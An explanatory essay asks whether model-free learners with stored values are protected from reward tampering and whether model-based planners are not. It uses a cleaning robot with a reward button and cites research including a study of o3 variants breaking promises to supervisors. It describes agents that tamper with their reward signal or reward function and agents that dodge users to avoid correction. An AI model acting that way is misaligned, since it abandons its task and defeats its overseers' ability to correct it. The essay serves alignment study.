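# Do stored values protect a learner from seeking reward itself? Model-free caching and model-based planning compared

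## Rewards, stored values and planning: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from a numerical reward. The system acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward that rates the result. Over many rounds, it adjusts its behaviour in ways that increase its reward. A designer chooses the reward to stand for some task, such as cleaning a room or winning a game. But sensors, code and memory produce the reward, and a capable enough system might raise it by interfering with them instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward tampering.

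Whether a system tampers may depend on how it chooses its actions. Some learners keep a record of how well each past action turned out and repeat the ones with the best record. Others predict what an action would lead to and score the predicted result. Learners of the first kind seem safe from any tampering they have never tried, while a system that predicts could work out in advance that tampering would score well. Testing this idea requires more exact terms.

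### States, actions and reward

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, as described in the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018). At each time step the learner observes a state s, which describes its situation, and picks an action a. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state s′. A reward function maps the state, action and next state to a single number r. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

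The reward signal is the number r that reaches the learner, and the reward function is the rule or device that produces it. Textbook problems place the reward function beyond the learner's reach, so the signal always matches the rule. In a real machine, the signal can differ from what the rule specifies, because an act might change the number in memory without changing the rule for what counts as a clean room.

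A learner that looked only at the next reward would do badly at most tasks, so the standard aim is the return, a sum of rewards over time:

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing acts. Because what follows an act usually depends partly on chance, the learner's target is the expected return, which is the average of this sum over the ways events could unfold under that policy.

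### Stored values

Q-learning is the simplest well-understood way to pursue that target from a record alone. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, present it as a method for learning to act well in a domain without building a map of it. The learner keeps a look-up table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. The entry is a cached value, a running estimate of the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions after that. Each time the learner acts, it adjusts the entry for what it has just done:

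Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, b))

The arrow means "becomes". The second bracket holds the new evidence, which is the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the state s′ that the action led to. To value that state, the learner looks up the entry for every action b available there and takes the largest (if the episode has ended, this term is 0). The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. At α = 0 the entry stays the same, at α = 1 the new evidence replaces it, and at α = 0.5 it moves halfway.

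The discounted term lets the method handle delayed rewards. An action that earns no immediate reward can still acquire a high value if it leads to a state where another action already has one. As the learner repeats the route, value spreads backwards through the table one step at a time.

Watkins and Dayan state explicitly that each update changes only the entry for the state and action just tried, while every other entry keeps its old value. An action that the learner has never taken therefore keeps its initial value. Watkins and Dayan proved that the entries converge to the correct values, given bounded rewards and suitable learning rates, but only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. Their proof also assumes that the values are stored in a table, and with other representations the method may not converge correctly.

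Some learners without a model do not store values of this kind. Policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, adjust action tendencies directly, making actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations. Q-learning and policy gradients are both model-free because neither requires the learner to predict an outcome before it chooses.

### Models and planning

Moerland and colleagues define a model as reversible access to how the environment works. A system with a model can predict what one action would lead to, return to the same starting point, and do the same for another action. A model-free learner has to continue from wherever its last action took it, as anyone must in the real world.

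Such a model has two parts. A transition model predicts the next state from the present state and a possible action, and a reward model predicts the reward that the situation would bring. To plan, the system runs the transition model through a candidate sequence of actions, predicts the reward at each step and adds up the rewards with the usual discount. It does the same for other sequences, then begins the one with the highest total. The system can evaluate a sequence this way without having carried it out before.

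In their survey, Moerland and colleagues treat reward prediction as a minor part of the model, usually the easier part to learn because it adds only one more number to predict. For tampering, reward is probably the harder part. It is easy to predict that a finger pressing a button will push it in, but the important prediction is the number that the reward model assigns to the result.

The pure model-free learner and the pure planner are better understood as two ends of a range, because many real systems mix the two approaches. Moerland and colleagues reserve the name "model-based reinforcement learning" for methods that use a model and also store a general solution, such as a table of values or a trained policy. AlphaZero, the board-game program, searches ahead using the known rules of the game and also has a trained policy and value function.

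### Getting reward, being shaped by it and aiming at it

Three claims about a system and reward are easy to confuse. The system may collect a great deal of reward, which might show only that it does its task well. Reward may have shaped it, in that past rewards set its stored values or trained its tendencies. Or it may aim at the reward signal itself. The last claim does not follow from the other two. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the case of a learner that receives reward only on reaching a goal, where the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours pursuing reward, the goal and red things equally, so a high score cannot show which of them the learner has learned to pursue.

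Telling them apart requires a choice between the reward and the object that usually brings it. Turner's example is pizza. Normally a person who eats a slice gets both the pizza and the reward that its taste releases in the brain. In the test, the person must choose between reward without pizza and pizza without reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over the completed task in choices like this. The test identifies reward-seeking, the disposition to choose what brings the reward signal even when this conflicts with the task or with the things that usually bring reward.

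Turner guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This preference would be evidence of reward-seeking only if pleasure and the brain's reward signal were the same thing, and Turner doubts that they are.

Turner's definition concerns behaviour alone, so an agent can meet it without representing reward or searching for ways to get it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, under which a model seeks reward only to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. This excludes the well-known program that learned, in a boat-racing game, to circle and crash into targets for points and never finish the race. They do not ask whether the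 model treats approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

Following this definition, they fine-tuned two copies of a language model on invented documents that implied opposite things about what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' behaviour. The models included versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. One task could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. This is good evidence that beliefs about reward can drive a trained model's choices, which the pizza test alone could not establish.

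For comparing learners that have models with learners that do not, however, the behavioural definition is better. A table learner that has pressed a tampering button many times and stored a high value for it will keep pressing it regardless of the task. This learner seeks reward under Turner's definition but not under that of Højmark and colleagues, because a table of numbers has no beliefs about graders. A definition that requires such beliefs would rule out reward seeking in every table learner from the start.

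### A robot with a panel

In a small example, a cleaning robot starts each episode in state S, facing a dirty room. It can work, which cleans the room, or go to a control panel, which puts it in state P. At the panel it can press a button that sets its reward register to 10, or return for no reward. The register is the place in memory where the learning algorithm reads the reward signal. Neither "press" nor "return" cleans the room.

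| State | Action | What happens | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | work | the room is clean; the episode ends | 1 |
| S | panel | the robot moves to P | 0 |
| P | press | the register reads 10; the episode ends | 10 |
| P | return | the episode ends | 0 |

The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and every stored value starts at 0.

Pressing the button is an especially direct form of tampering. The post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* sorts tampering by where the agent interferes. The agent can feed false inputs to the reward function, as the robot would by covering its camera. It can change the reward function, say by rewriting the rule for what counts as clean. Or it can interfere with the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm. The post calls this third kind wireheading and gives setting the reward register as one example.

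All of these differ from specification gaming, in which the agent leaves the reward process alone and exploits a badly chosen rule. For example, a robot rewarded for the absence of visible litter might sweep the litter under a rug. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that what people call reward hacking in language models is almost entirely specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers to a program's tests directly into the code. The robot's button is clearly part of the reward process, but some cases are harder to classify. Readers of that essay discussed a model that had to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer to show zero. One saw this as an attack on the measure itself, while another preferred to class the timer, like a camera, as an input to the reward function.

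The example differs from the pizza case in one respect: the robot also gets reward for doing the task. Pressing shows that the robot has put the reward signal above the task, but working is much weaker evidence of what it prefers, since it may never have pressed or never have predicted what pressing would do. So how a learner first comes to press is a separate question from what it does afterwards.

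### The argument in two premises

The argument that stored values protect a learner, and that planning exposes it, rests on two premises:

1. Stored values cannot favour an action that the learner has never tried.
2. A planner with a reward model can favour such an action.

In the example, the entry for "press" stays at 0 until the robot presses the button, however many rooms it cleans, so the table gives the robot no reason to press it. The robot might still press it by accident while exploring, but the premise is only about which actions the stored values favor. It also doesn't cover the robot's next visit to the panel, after a first press has raised the entry above 0. A planner, by contrast, might have a reward model that predicts 10 for "press", so it could score the route through the panel highly on the first day.

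A planner could seek reward itself, but whether it will depends on what its reward model predicts for a button that nobody has pressed, and on how it scores plans. One planner might score a plan by the reward signal it expects to receive, while another might use its current reward function to score the predicted outcome, a room that is still dirty. Readers of *Clarifying wireheading terminology* disagreed on this point. One argued that planning solves the problem, because a planner that judges plans by its current values would not tamper with its camera, since that would mean less trash cleaned up. Another replied that those values could rank tampering highly, so the outcome depends on what the values are.

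## Why stored values do not recommend untried tampering, and when they can

The first premise was that stored values cannot favour an action the learner has never tried. This is true of a robot that keeps a separate entry for every state and action, starts every entry at 0, earns positive rewards for its task and trains only on real experience. If any of these conditions fails, the premise can fail.

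### One entry for each action

Suppose the robot works in every episode. Each update moves the entry for "work" halfway towards 1, so it stands at 0.5 after one clean room, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. The entry for "panel" stays at 0, because each update changes only the entry for the action just taken. The reward of 10 for pressing the button is used only in the update for "press". The robot never presses the button, so that update never happens, and the table would be the same however large the reward was.

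Going to the panel without pressing doesn't change the stored values either. The update for "panel" adds the reward for the trip, which is 0, to 0.9 times the larger of the two entries at the panel, which are both 0.

Those two equal entries also show how limited the premise is. They give the robot no reason to press the button, but no reason to avoid it either, so a robot that breaks ties at random will press it on about half of its first visits to the panel. The value of "work" in state S keeps the robot away from the button, but this protection is missing in the first episode, when "work" and "panel" both have a value of 0.

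In the convergence proof for Q-learning, an untried action also keeps its starting value. Watkins and Dayan describe writing each step of experience on a card and stacking the cards in order, above a bottom card that holds the starting values. To value an action in a given state, one searches down from the top for a card that records that pair. At each matching card, one flips a biased coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the learning rate. One replays the card on heads, and on tails throws it away and searches on. The learner's stored values equal the best returns obtainable in this card game. If the learner never took an action in a state, the deck has no matching card, so the search always ends at the bottom card, which gives the action's starting value.

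Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove a matching result for a Q-learner that trains only on a fixed record of past experience. Its table converges to the correct values for an altered world, where any action missing from the record ends the episode and gives a reward equal to that action's initial value in the table.

Part of the reason also applies to learners that don't use tables. Imagine two houses that differ only in the reward for pressing a button, which is 10 in one and a million in the other. A robot that never presses the button has the same experiences in both houses, so it learns the same things. The same is true of a robot with a neural network or a planner, as long as nothing else in the house reveals the button's reward. With a table, the entry for pressing the button also stays at its starting value, whereas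 another kind of learner might guess a high value.

Q-learning provably finds the best policy if the learner keeps trying everything, but doing so also removes the protection. Such a robot would learn that "press" is worth 10 and "panel" is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it would stop cleaning. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner accepts this for learners that meet the conditions of convergence theorems, and compares them to a person whose learning algorithm forces a trip across the world to take a very rewarding drug. Turner argues that real learners do not meet these conditions, because a machine that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. This is a good reason to doubt that a robot will try everything in the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will press a button in the next room, which it might easily reach through random exploration.

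### Trained tendencies

Turner's own argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust action tendencies directly. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, each action that the learner takes in an episode leads to this change:

change in θ = η · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the adjustable numbers that define the policy, η is the step size, R is the total reward in the episode, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The last term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely, and a larger R means a larger step in that direction. Like the table update, the formula uses only actions the learner took and rewards it received.

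Suppose the robot begins with equal tendencies to work and to visit the panel in state S, so each has a probability of 50%. With a step size of 0.5 and the standard (softmax) way of turning tendencies into probabilities, cleaning one room raises the probability of working to 62% and lowers the probability of visiting the panel to 38%. Unlike a table entry, the tendency towards an untried action changes, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. If cleaning the room brought a penalty of −1 instead, the probability of visiting the panel would rise to 62%, so a robot can drift towards the panel just because its work has gone badly.

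Turner applies the reinforcement argument to an AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. The rewards strengthen its tendencies to recognise trash, grab it and put it away. Suppose the AI then works out that the button causes this strengthening. Turner questions why it would seize the button, since no earlier reward has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button. On this view, the AI can know what the button does and still have no motive to press it.

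The essay first described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew that description in November 2022, saying it was not true in general, and now writes that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The new wording is more accurate, but it implies weaker protection against untried tampering, because a "kind" of action can include actions the learner has never tried.

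In a note added in September 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradients. Turner thinks the main lessons also apply to many systems with models, but makes an exception for explicit search. If a system mainly searches for whatever scores highest on an explicit reward criterion, Turner agrees that it optimises reward. The essay's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Turner's argument therefore supports the first premise and is compatible with the second.

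### High starting values

Each entry in the table needs a value before learning starts. If the designer sets "panel" to 5 and leaves the other entries at 0, the robot goes to the panel in its first episode because 5 is the largest entry in state S. Each time it returns without pressing, the entry halves, first to 2.5 and then to 1.25. It never reaches 0, so a robot that always chose the action with the highest entry, and always returned from the panel without pressing, would never clean a room.

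If only "panel" has a high value, the robot goes to the button but has no reason to press it. But designers who use high starting values usually raise every entry, because this makes a learner try everything. Whatever it does first turns out worse than estimated, so it tries something else. The table below shows what happens if every entry starts at 5 and every tie is broken against tampering.

| Episode | Choice in S | Choice at the panel | Entries that change |
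|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | work | none | work: 3 |
| 2 | panel | return | panel: 4.75; return: 2.5 |
| 3 | panel | press | panel: 4.625; press: 7.5 |

The robot presses the button in its third episode without making a single random move.

Even a starting value of 0 can be high compared with learned values. If cleaning a room used energy and earned nothing, for a total reward of −1, one day's work would lower the robot's entry for "work" to −0.5, and the unchanged 0 for "panel" would be the highest value available. Such tasks are common because designers often give a learner a negative reward for each step so that it finishes sooner.

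Neural networks also have starting values, which usually come from random initial weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the maximum in the Q-learning update may then select an action that is absent from the data, just because its starting value happens to be high.

None of this depends on how much reward the button gives. With a starting value of 5, the robot would go to a button that did nothing as readily as to one that set the register to 10.

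### Values that spread to similar actions

A table becomes impractical when a learner sees through a camera, because the learner will hardly ever see the same image twice. Most modern systems therefore use a neural network, which computes a value from features of the state and action. Training the network on one action also changes its estimates for actions with similar features. This usually helps, because the learner does not have to start from nothing in every new room.

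For example, suppose the robot estimates an action's value by adding one weight for each of the action's features. The two features that matter here are whether the action involves a button and whether it involves the control panel. The robot has often started the dishwasher by pushing a button, and earned 1 each time. It has also earned 1 each time it wiped dust off the panel. Both weights settle at 1 to fit these rewards.

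| Action | Features | Reward received | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| start the dishwasher | button | 1 | 1 |
| wipe the panel | panel | 1 | 1 |
| press the panel's button | button, panel | none yet | 2 |

The untried action gets a higher value than any reward the robot has ever received, so the robot will press the button on its next visit to the panel. The estimate can also spread to earlier steps, because many learners store past steps and train on them again. Replaying an old trip to the panel would move the value of "panel" in state S towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Once that value passed 1, the value of working, the robot would leave a dirty room to press a button it had never pressed.

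The estimate of 2 does not depend on the 10 that the button gives, and it would be the same if the button shut the robot down. Resemblance to other buttons could just as well protect the robot. If those buttons had brought penalties, the weight for "button" would be negative, and the robot would avoid this one.

Fujimoto and colleagues call this kind of mistake extrapolation error, and found it in practice. They trained DDPG to control a simulated one-legged robot from recorded experience alone. DDPG uses one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. In one test, the recorded experience was a million steps by an expert. The learner soon began to choose actions that the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. In another test, two DDPG agents trained at the same time on the same data, which only one of them collected. The other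 did much worse in every trial.

Such errors can go in either direction, but a learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one that is overestimated. As Fujimoto and colleagues note, overestimation may help a learner that can still try actions, since it tries the overrated action, gets less than it estimated and corrects the value. Tampering is an unfortunate exception, because pressing the button really does give a reward of 10, and trying it would raise the estimate from 2.

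Methods for learning from fixed records are often designed to restore the protection that a table provides. Fujimoto and colleagues restrict the learner to actions that resemble those in its data for similar states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes another approach that lowers the value of any action the data covers poorly. Either approach would probably keep the robot from pressing the button if the record contained no presses.

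Trained tendencies also generalize to new situations. In Turner's example, someone who already runs away from wolves meets a bear and learns to run away from large furry animals. In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a harder case, in which training strengthens a general rule. If a system understands the world well, it will tend to get more reward by following the rule "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" than by following "try to complete the task", so training should favour the first rule. That rule would also apply to a button the system had never pressed.

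Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replied that the system might first come to want the task completed, from early examples that paired the task with reward, and then avoid situations that would teach it to want something else. Christiano thought this would work only if the reward function matched the task perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI that learns from human ratings and can almost always do slightly better by reasoning about which action people will rate most highly. With a grader like that, ordinary training would reward following the rule even without tampering, so Christiano's objection seems strong. But following the rule requires predicting rewards, so the objection applies to networks that learn to plan and does not show that stored tendencies alone would lead a system to the button.

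### Training on imagined experience

Even if its stored values start at 0, a learner can come to favour an action it has never taken if it trains on hypothetical steps. Dyna, a 1990 design that Sutton describes in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, trains this way. It stores values and also learns a model of its surroundings. After each real action, it uses the outcome to update both the values and the model. It also updates the values by the same rule from hypothetical experiences, in which the model supplies the next state and reward. When it acts, it only looks up the stored values. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes this as "fully reactive" execution, with no planning between perception and action.

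Suppose the cleaning robot's model predicts a reward of 10 for pressing the button. One imagined press moves the entry for "press" from 0 to 5. One imagined trip to the panel then moves the entry for "panel" to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, which is more than "work" can ever reach. In the next real episode the robot goes to the panel and presses the button, although it only compares table entries at that moment. People may train their habits in a similar way when they imagine doing something.

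Imagined steps can make learning much faster. Sutton tested Dyna in a small maze that gave a reward only at the goal. Halfway through the second trip, a learner without imagined steps had learned just the last move before the goal. A learner with 100 imagined steps for each real one had worked out much of the route, and generally took the best path by its fourth trip.

Whether Dyna gets around the table's protection depends on its model. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, the original version stored both its values and its model in tables. Such a model contains nothing about the button until the robot has pressed it. In one version, Sutton let the learner imagine actions it had never tried, but he assumed that they would bring no reward and change nothing.

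That version also had an exploration bonus of ε√n, where n is the number of steps since the learner last tried the action and ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.1, an action untried for 400 steps gets a bonus of 2. After enough imagined steps, this would send the robot to the button, because 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 is more than the 1 for working. In one of Sutton's experiments, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps in a maze where the learners already knew a longer route. Only the learner with the bonus found it. The other learners' models did not contain the shortcut, so imagining more steps could not reveal it, and the same is true of a button that the robot has never pressed.

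In *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) prove that, for deterministic problems with a fixed reward function, first learning a model that generalises can narrow down the possible values of actions further than learning the values directly from the same data. A model in the form of a table brings no such gain.

They also compared the two approaches in mazes of 3 × 3 squares, where each step gave a reward of −1 until the learner reached the goal. The learners had data on every possible move in mazes with one wall. For certain mazes with two walls, they had data only on the moves that followed the path to the goal. One learner trained its value network directly on this data, and another trained the same kind of network on steps that a learned model generated.

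In one of the two-wall mazes, the path led right from the middle square of the bottom row. In all the one-wall mazes, moving up from that square was better than moving right. Young and colleagues predicted that the first learner would wrongly carry this preference over to the new maze, where the data contained no upward move from that square. They predicted that the learner with the model would succeed. The effect of a move depends only on the learner's position and whether a wall is in the way, and the model could learn this from the one-wall mazes. Over 30 runs, the first learner failed and the second succeeded.

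A system can therefore store accurate values for actions it has never taken in that situation. This is probably the most serious exception to the premise where tampering is concerned. High starting values and resemblance produce guesses that ignore what the button does, but imagined steps can turn a correct prediction about the button into a stored value. However, the rewards in these mazes were easy to predict, and a model might not predict a reward of 10 for a button that nobody had pressed.

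Imagined experience can also make a learner worse. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found that adding imagined experience significantly lowered performance in most tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems, although the same methods did well on similar tasks in another set. *MAD-TD* (2024) presents a method that takes only 5% of its training data from a model. This is meant to correct value networks where real data is scarce, while limiting the damage from the model's errors. Such a correction could also protect the robot. If the model predicted no reward for pressing the panel's button, imagined presses would lower the mistaken estimate of 2 towards 0.

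### Stored predictions of where an action leads

The successor representation lies between stored values and planning. It splits each value into two parts, a prediction of which states will follow an action and a record of how rewarding each state is:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · w(s′)

M(s, a, s′) is the number of future visits to state s′ that the learner expects after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The weight w(s′) is the reward for reaching s′, and the sum runs over all states. The learner stores M and w, so it chooses without simulating anything. But if the reward for a state changes, the value of every action that leads there changes immediately.

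Suppose a technician disconnects the button, and the robot presses it on several visits and gets nothing. A Q-learner would store 0 for both "press" and "panel". A robot using the successor representation would also compute values of 0, but it would have learned that going to the panel leads to a pressed button one step later, so M is 0.9. The technician then reconnects the button and presses it while the robot stands nearby, and the robot receives 10. Once the weight for "button pressed" reaches 10, the value of "panel" is 0.9 × 10 = 9, without another visit. The Q-learner's entry for "press" would still be 0.

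This robot favours tampering even though tampering has never brought it reward, but only because it has pressed the button before. If it had never pressed the button, a table of predictions that started at 0 would not link "press" to a pressed button, so the new weight would make no difference. A planner would not need that experience if its transition model correctly predicted that pressing a button pushes it in.

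### How much of the protection comes from the table

Suppose a wiring diagram beside the panel shows that the button writes 10 to the reward register. A planner that could read the diagram might add this fact to its model and press the button the same day. A tabular Q-learner could not use the fact, because a table entry changes only when the learner takes the corresponding action, in reality or in imagination. This part of the protection comes from storing values, since information about tampering doesn't change the learner's choices until an update turns it into a value.

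The rest comes from storing values in a table, where training on one action doesn't change the value of another. In a network it can, so the network might give the button a high value because of the dishwasher, or because its training has linked diagrams of this kind with reward. Large modern systems rarely keep their values in a table, so an untried action won't necessarily keep a low value, even if the system never plans.

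## What a planner scores: the future reward signal or the present reward function

A planner that has read the wiring diagram can predict what the button does. Whether it presses the button depends on how it scores the predicted outcome.

Suppose the cleaning robot has a correct model of the room, the panel and the reward register. It could score each plan by the reward signal it expects to receive. Going to the panel and pressing the button is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 1 for cleaning the room. A signal-maximising planner would therefore go to the panel on its first day, even though it has never pressed the button.

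The other way is to apply the robot's current reward function to the predicted outcome. Suppose this function counts clean rooms. Pressing the button leaves the room dirty, so that plan scores 0, and a current-reward planner cleans the room.

| Plan | Predicted room | Predicted register | Signal-maximising score | Current-reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| panel, then press | dirty | 10 | 9 | 0 |
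| panel, then return | dirty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both planners predict the same events, but only the first can favour tampering it has never tried.

The signal-maximising planner can choose the button even if it is unsure that the button works. If pressing gives 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, the plan is worth 9p, which exceeds the 1 from working once p passes 1/9, or about 11%. The planner can also choose a distant button if its search reaches far enough. If the robot could press it only after 21 other steps, the reward would still be worth 10 × 0.9²¹, or about 1.09. A planner that looked only one step ahead would calculate 0 for going to the panel and 1 for working, so it would clean the room.

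Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, found that the length of the planner's search mattered in simulations too. Their agent, a computable approximation of AIXI that planned by sampling possible futures, looked for a reward dispenser on a grid. The grid also had a blue tile that, once visited, replaced every later reward with about 10¹⁶. Agents with little computing power sometimes failed to use the tile, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently did. In other versions the tile changed the reward function or the agent's observations, and the agent tampered there as well. The agent knew from the start where everything was except the dispenser, so the simulations show how such a planner scores tampering it already knows about, but not that it would discover the opportunity by itself.

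### A reward function that the agent can change

The robot's button changes the reward signal but not the reward function. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse agents that can also rewrite the function. They divide the state of the world into S, the ordinary facts such as where objects are, and Θ, the settings of the reward function. The reward at step t is R(S_t; Θ_t), so the settings at that step determine how much reward those facts produce.

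Their main example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is:

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so Θ_diamond starts at +1 and Θ_rock at −1. But the agent can flip either setting between +1 and −1 by stepping on that setting's tile in the grid.

Suppose there are one diamond and three rocks. An agent that does the task brings in the diamond and earns 1 per step. If it first steps on the rock tile, it can bring in everything and earn 4 per step. Under the original settings, that goal area would be worth 1 − 3 = −2.

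An agent that plans from the present step t to the last step m could add up either of two sums:

Signal-maximising: R(S_t; Θ_t) + R(S_t+1; Θ_t+1) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

Current-reward: R(S_t; Θ_t) + R(S_t+1; Θ_t) + … + R(S_m; Θ_t)

The two differ only in the settings. The first sum scores each future state with the settings that will hold by then, and the second scores every state with today's settings. In simplified pseudo-code, the two planners look like this:

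```
Signal-maximising planner
  for each possible policy:
      simulate the future states S and settings Θ
      score = total of R(S_k; Θ_k)
  take the first action of the policy with the best score

Current-reward planner
  for each possible policy:
      simulate the future states S
      score = total of R(S_k; Θ_t)
  take the first action of the policy with the best score
```

The first planner steps on the rock tile because it simulates the new settings and uses them to score the rocks. The second may also predict that the tile flips a setting, but the flip adds nothing to its score. Everitt and Hutter trace the second planner's scoring rule to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

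### When the agent's aim will change

A current-reward planner chooses each action afresh, using whatever settings it has at the time. If someone changes those settings, it may undo its earlier work. For example, it might carry rocks into the goal area and later carry them out to make space for diamonds. Everitt and Hutter call this time-inconsistency (TI) and distinguish two kinds of planner by how they deal with it.

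The pseudo-code above describes a TI-unaware planner, which assumes that it will follow today's plan to the end. A TI-aware planner takes into account that new settings would lead it to act differently. It works backwards from the last step:

```
TI-aware planner
  for k = the last step, back to the present:
      for each state S and settings Θ possible at step k:
          find the action with the highest total of R(S_i; Θ),
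          given the actions already found for later steps
  take the action found for the present state and settings
```

The difference matters most when a user wants to correct a mistake. Suppose the user has set the two signs the wrong way round, so that a rock counts +1 and a diamond −1. The user is waiting beside the short path to the rocks and will swap the signs when the agent comes past. On the short path the agent would have time to bring in three rocks, or the one diamond if its aim changes. On a detour that avoids the user, it would have time for only two rocks. Counting only what ends up in the goal area, the planners score the routes as follows:

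| Route | Signal-maximising | TI-aware | TI-unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| short path, past the user | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| detour | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The TI-aware planner predicts that it would fetch the diamond if the user corrected it. Its present settings count that as a loss, so it takes the detour to avoid the user and gathers two rocks. The TI-unaware planner takes the short path and accepts the correction only because it wrongly expects to keep gathering rocks afterwards. Once the user corrects it, it brings in the diamond. The signal-maximising planner also avoids the user, because the mistaken settings would give it more reward.

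Everitt and Hutter describe a similar case in which an expert and a fool both chase the agent to give it feedback. A TI-aware agent runs from both to protect its current settings. If either one catches it and changes its settings, it then runs only from the other, to protect the new settings. This behavior is useful against accidents and attackers, but it also makes the agent resist its own users.

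A TI-unaware agent has the opposite weakness. It has no reason to change or protect its settings, so it would walk across the tiles if they lay on the shortest route, and it could then end up pursuing the reverse of its original aim. A TI-unaware cleaning robot might likewise change what it counts as a clean room by accident while dusting the panel.

An agent that is indifferent to later changes in its reward function can also do damage without any tampering. In another of Everitt and Hutter's examples, an agent can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. It can predict that the user will want only a million diamonds and will then try to change its reward function. A TI-unaware agent starts the process anyway, because its present function rewards every diamond. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the reward function could penalise such plans, but leave open whether anyone can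 specify the penalties reliably in a complex world.

They also work out the scores for a small case in which the settings come from feedback. The user wants diamonds, and the expert has already told the agent so. The agent has two actions left. An attempt to get a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, while an attempt to get a rock always succeeds. The fool always asks for rocks, and the reward follows the latest feedback, whoever gave it. Trying twice for a diamond has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Visiting the fool and then taking a rock earns a certain reward of 1, so a signal-maximising agent does that. A TI-unaware agent gives that plan a score of 0, because it uses the feedback it already has, so it tries for diamonds.

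Another remedy is to treat feedback as evidence about what the user wants. If the agent knows that the fool asks for rocks whatever the user prefers, it learns nothing from visiting the fool and cannot raise its score by doing so. It also has a reason to keep the user able to give feedback, since the expert's answers are informative. But this works only if the designer correctly specifies how reliable each source is. An agent that trusted the expert and the fool equally might ask both and average their answers.

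*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) deliberately builds the error about the future into the agent's design. The agent finds the best action in a world model that differs from the real world, then takes that action in the real world. Holtman applies this method to an agent whose reward function people can keep improving through an input terminal, and the altered model suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those improvements. Like the TI-unaware planner, this agent does not interfere with corrections because its planning leaves out some of their effects.

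### Conditions on the reward function

Everitt and Hutter reach their results using causal influence diagrams, which draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent may have an incentive to tamper with something if arrows lead from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. For a signal-maximising agent, the arrows lead from an action to the later settings and then directly to the reward. For a current-reward agent, the later settings can affect the score only by changing what the agent does next. The TI-aware planner accounts for this route and therefore guards its settings, while the TI-unaware planner ignores it.

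The diagrams show incentives, which Everitt and Hutter take as a guide to how agents behave as they become more capable. They accept that a real system's behaviour also depends on its training algorithm, its data and chance. The result for TI-unaware planners holds only under three conditions, even as a claim about incentives.

First, the reward function has to be private, meaning that it affects the rest of the world only through the agent's own actions. Everitt and Hutter mention games in which players can read each other's code, where changing one's own reward function can be essential to making a good contract. Suppose a second robot lends its vacuum cleaner only to robots whose code visibly rewards returning it. A cleaning robot whose present function rewards clean rooms could then have a good reason to rewrite that function.

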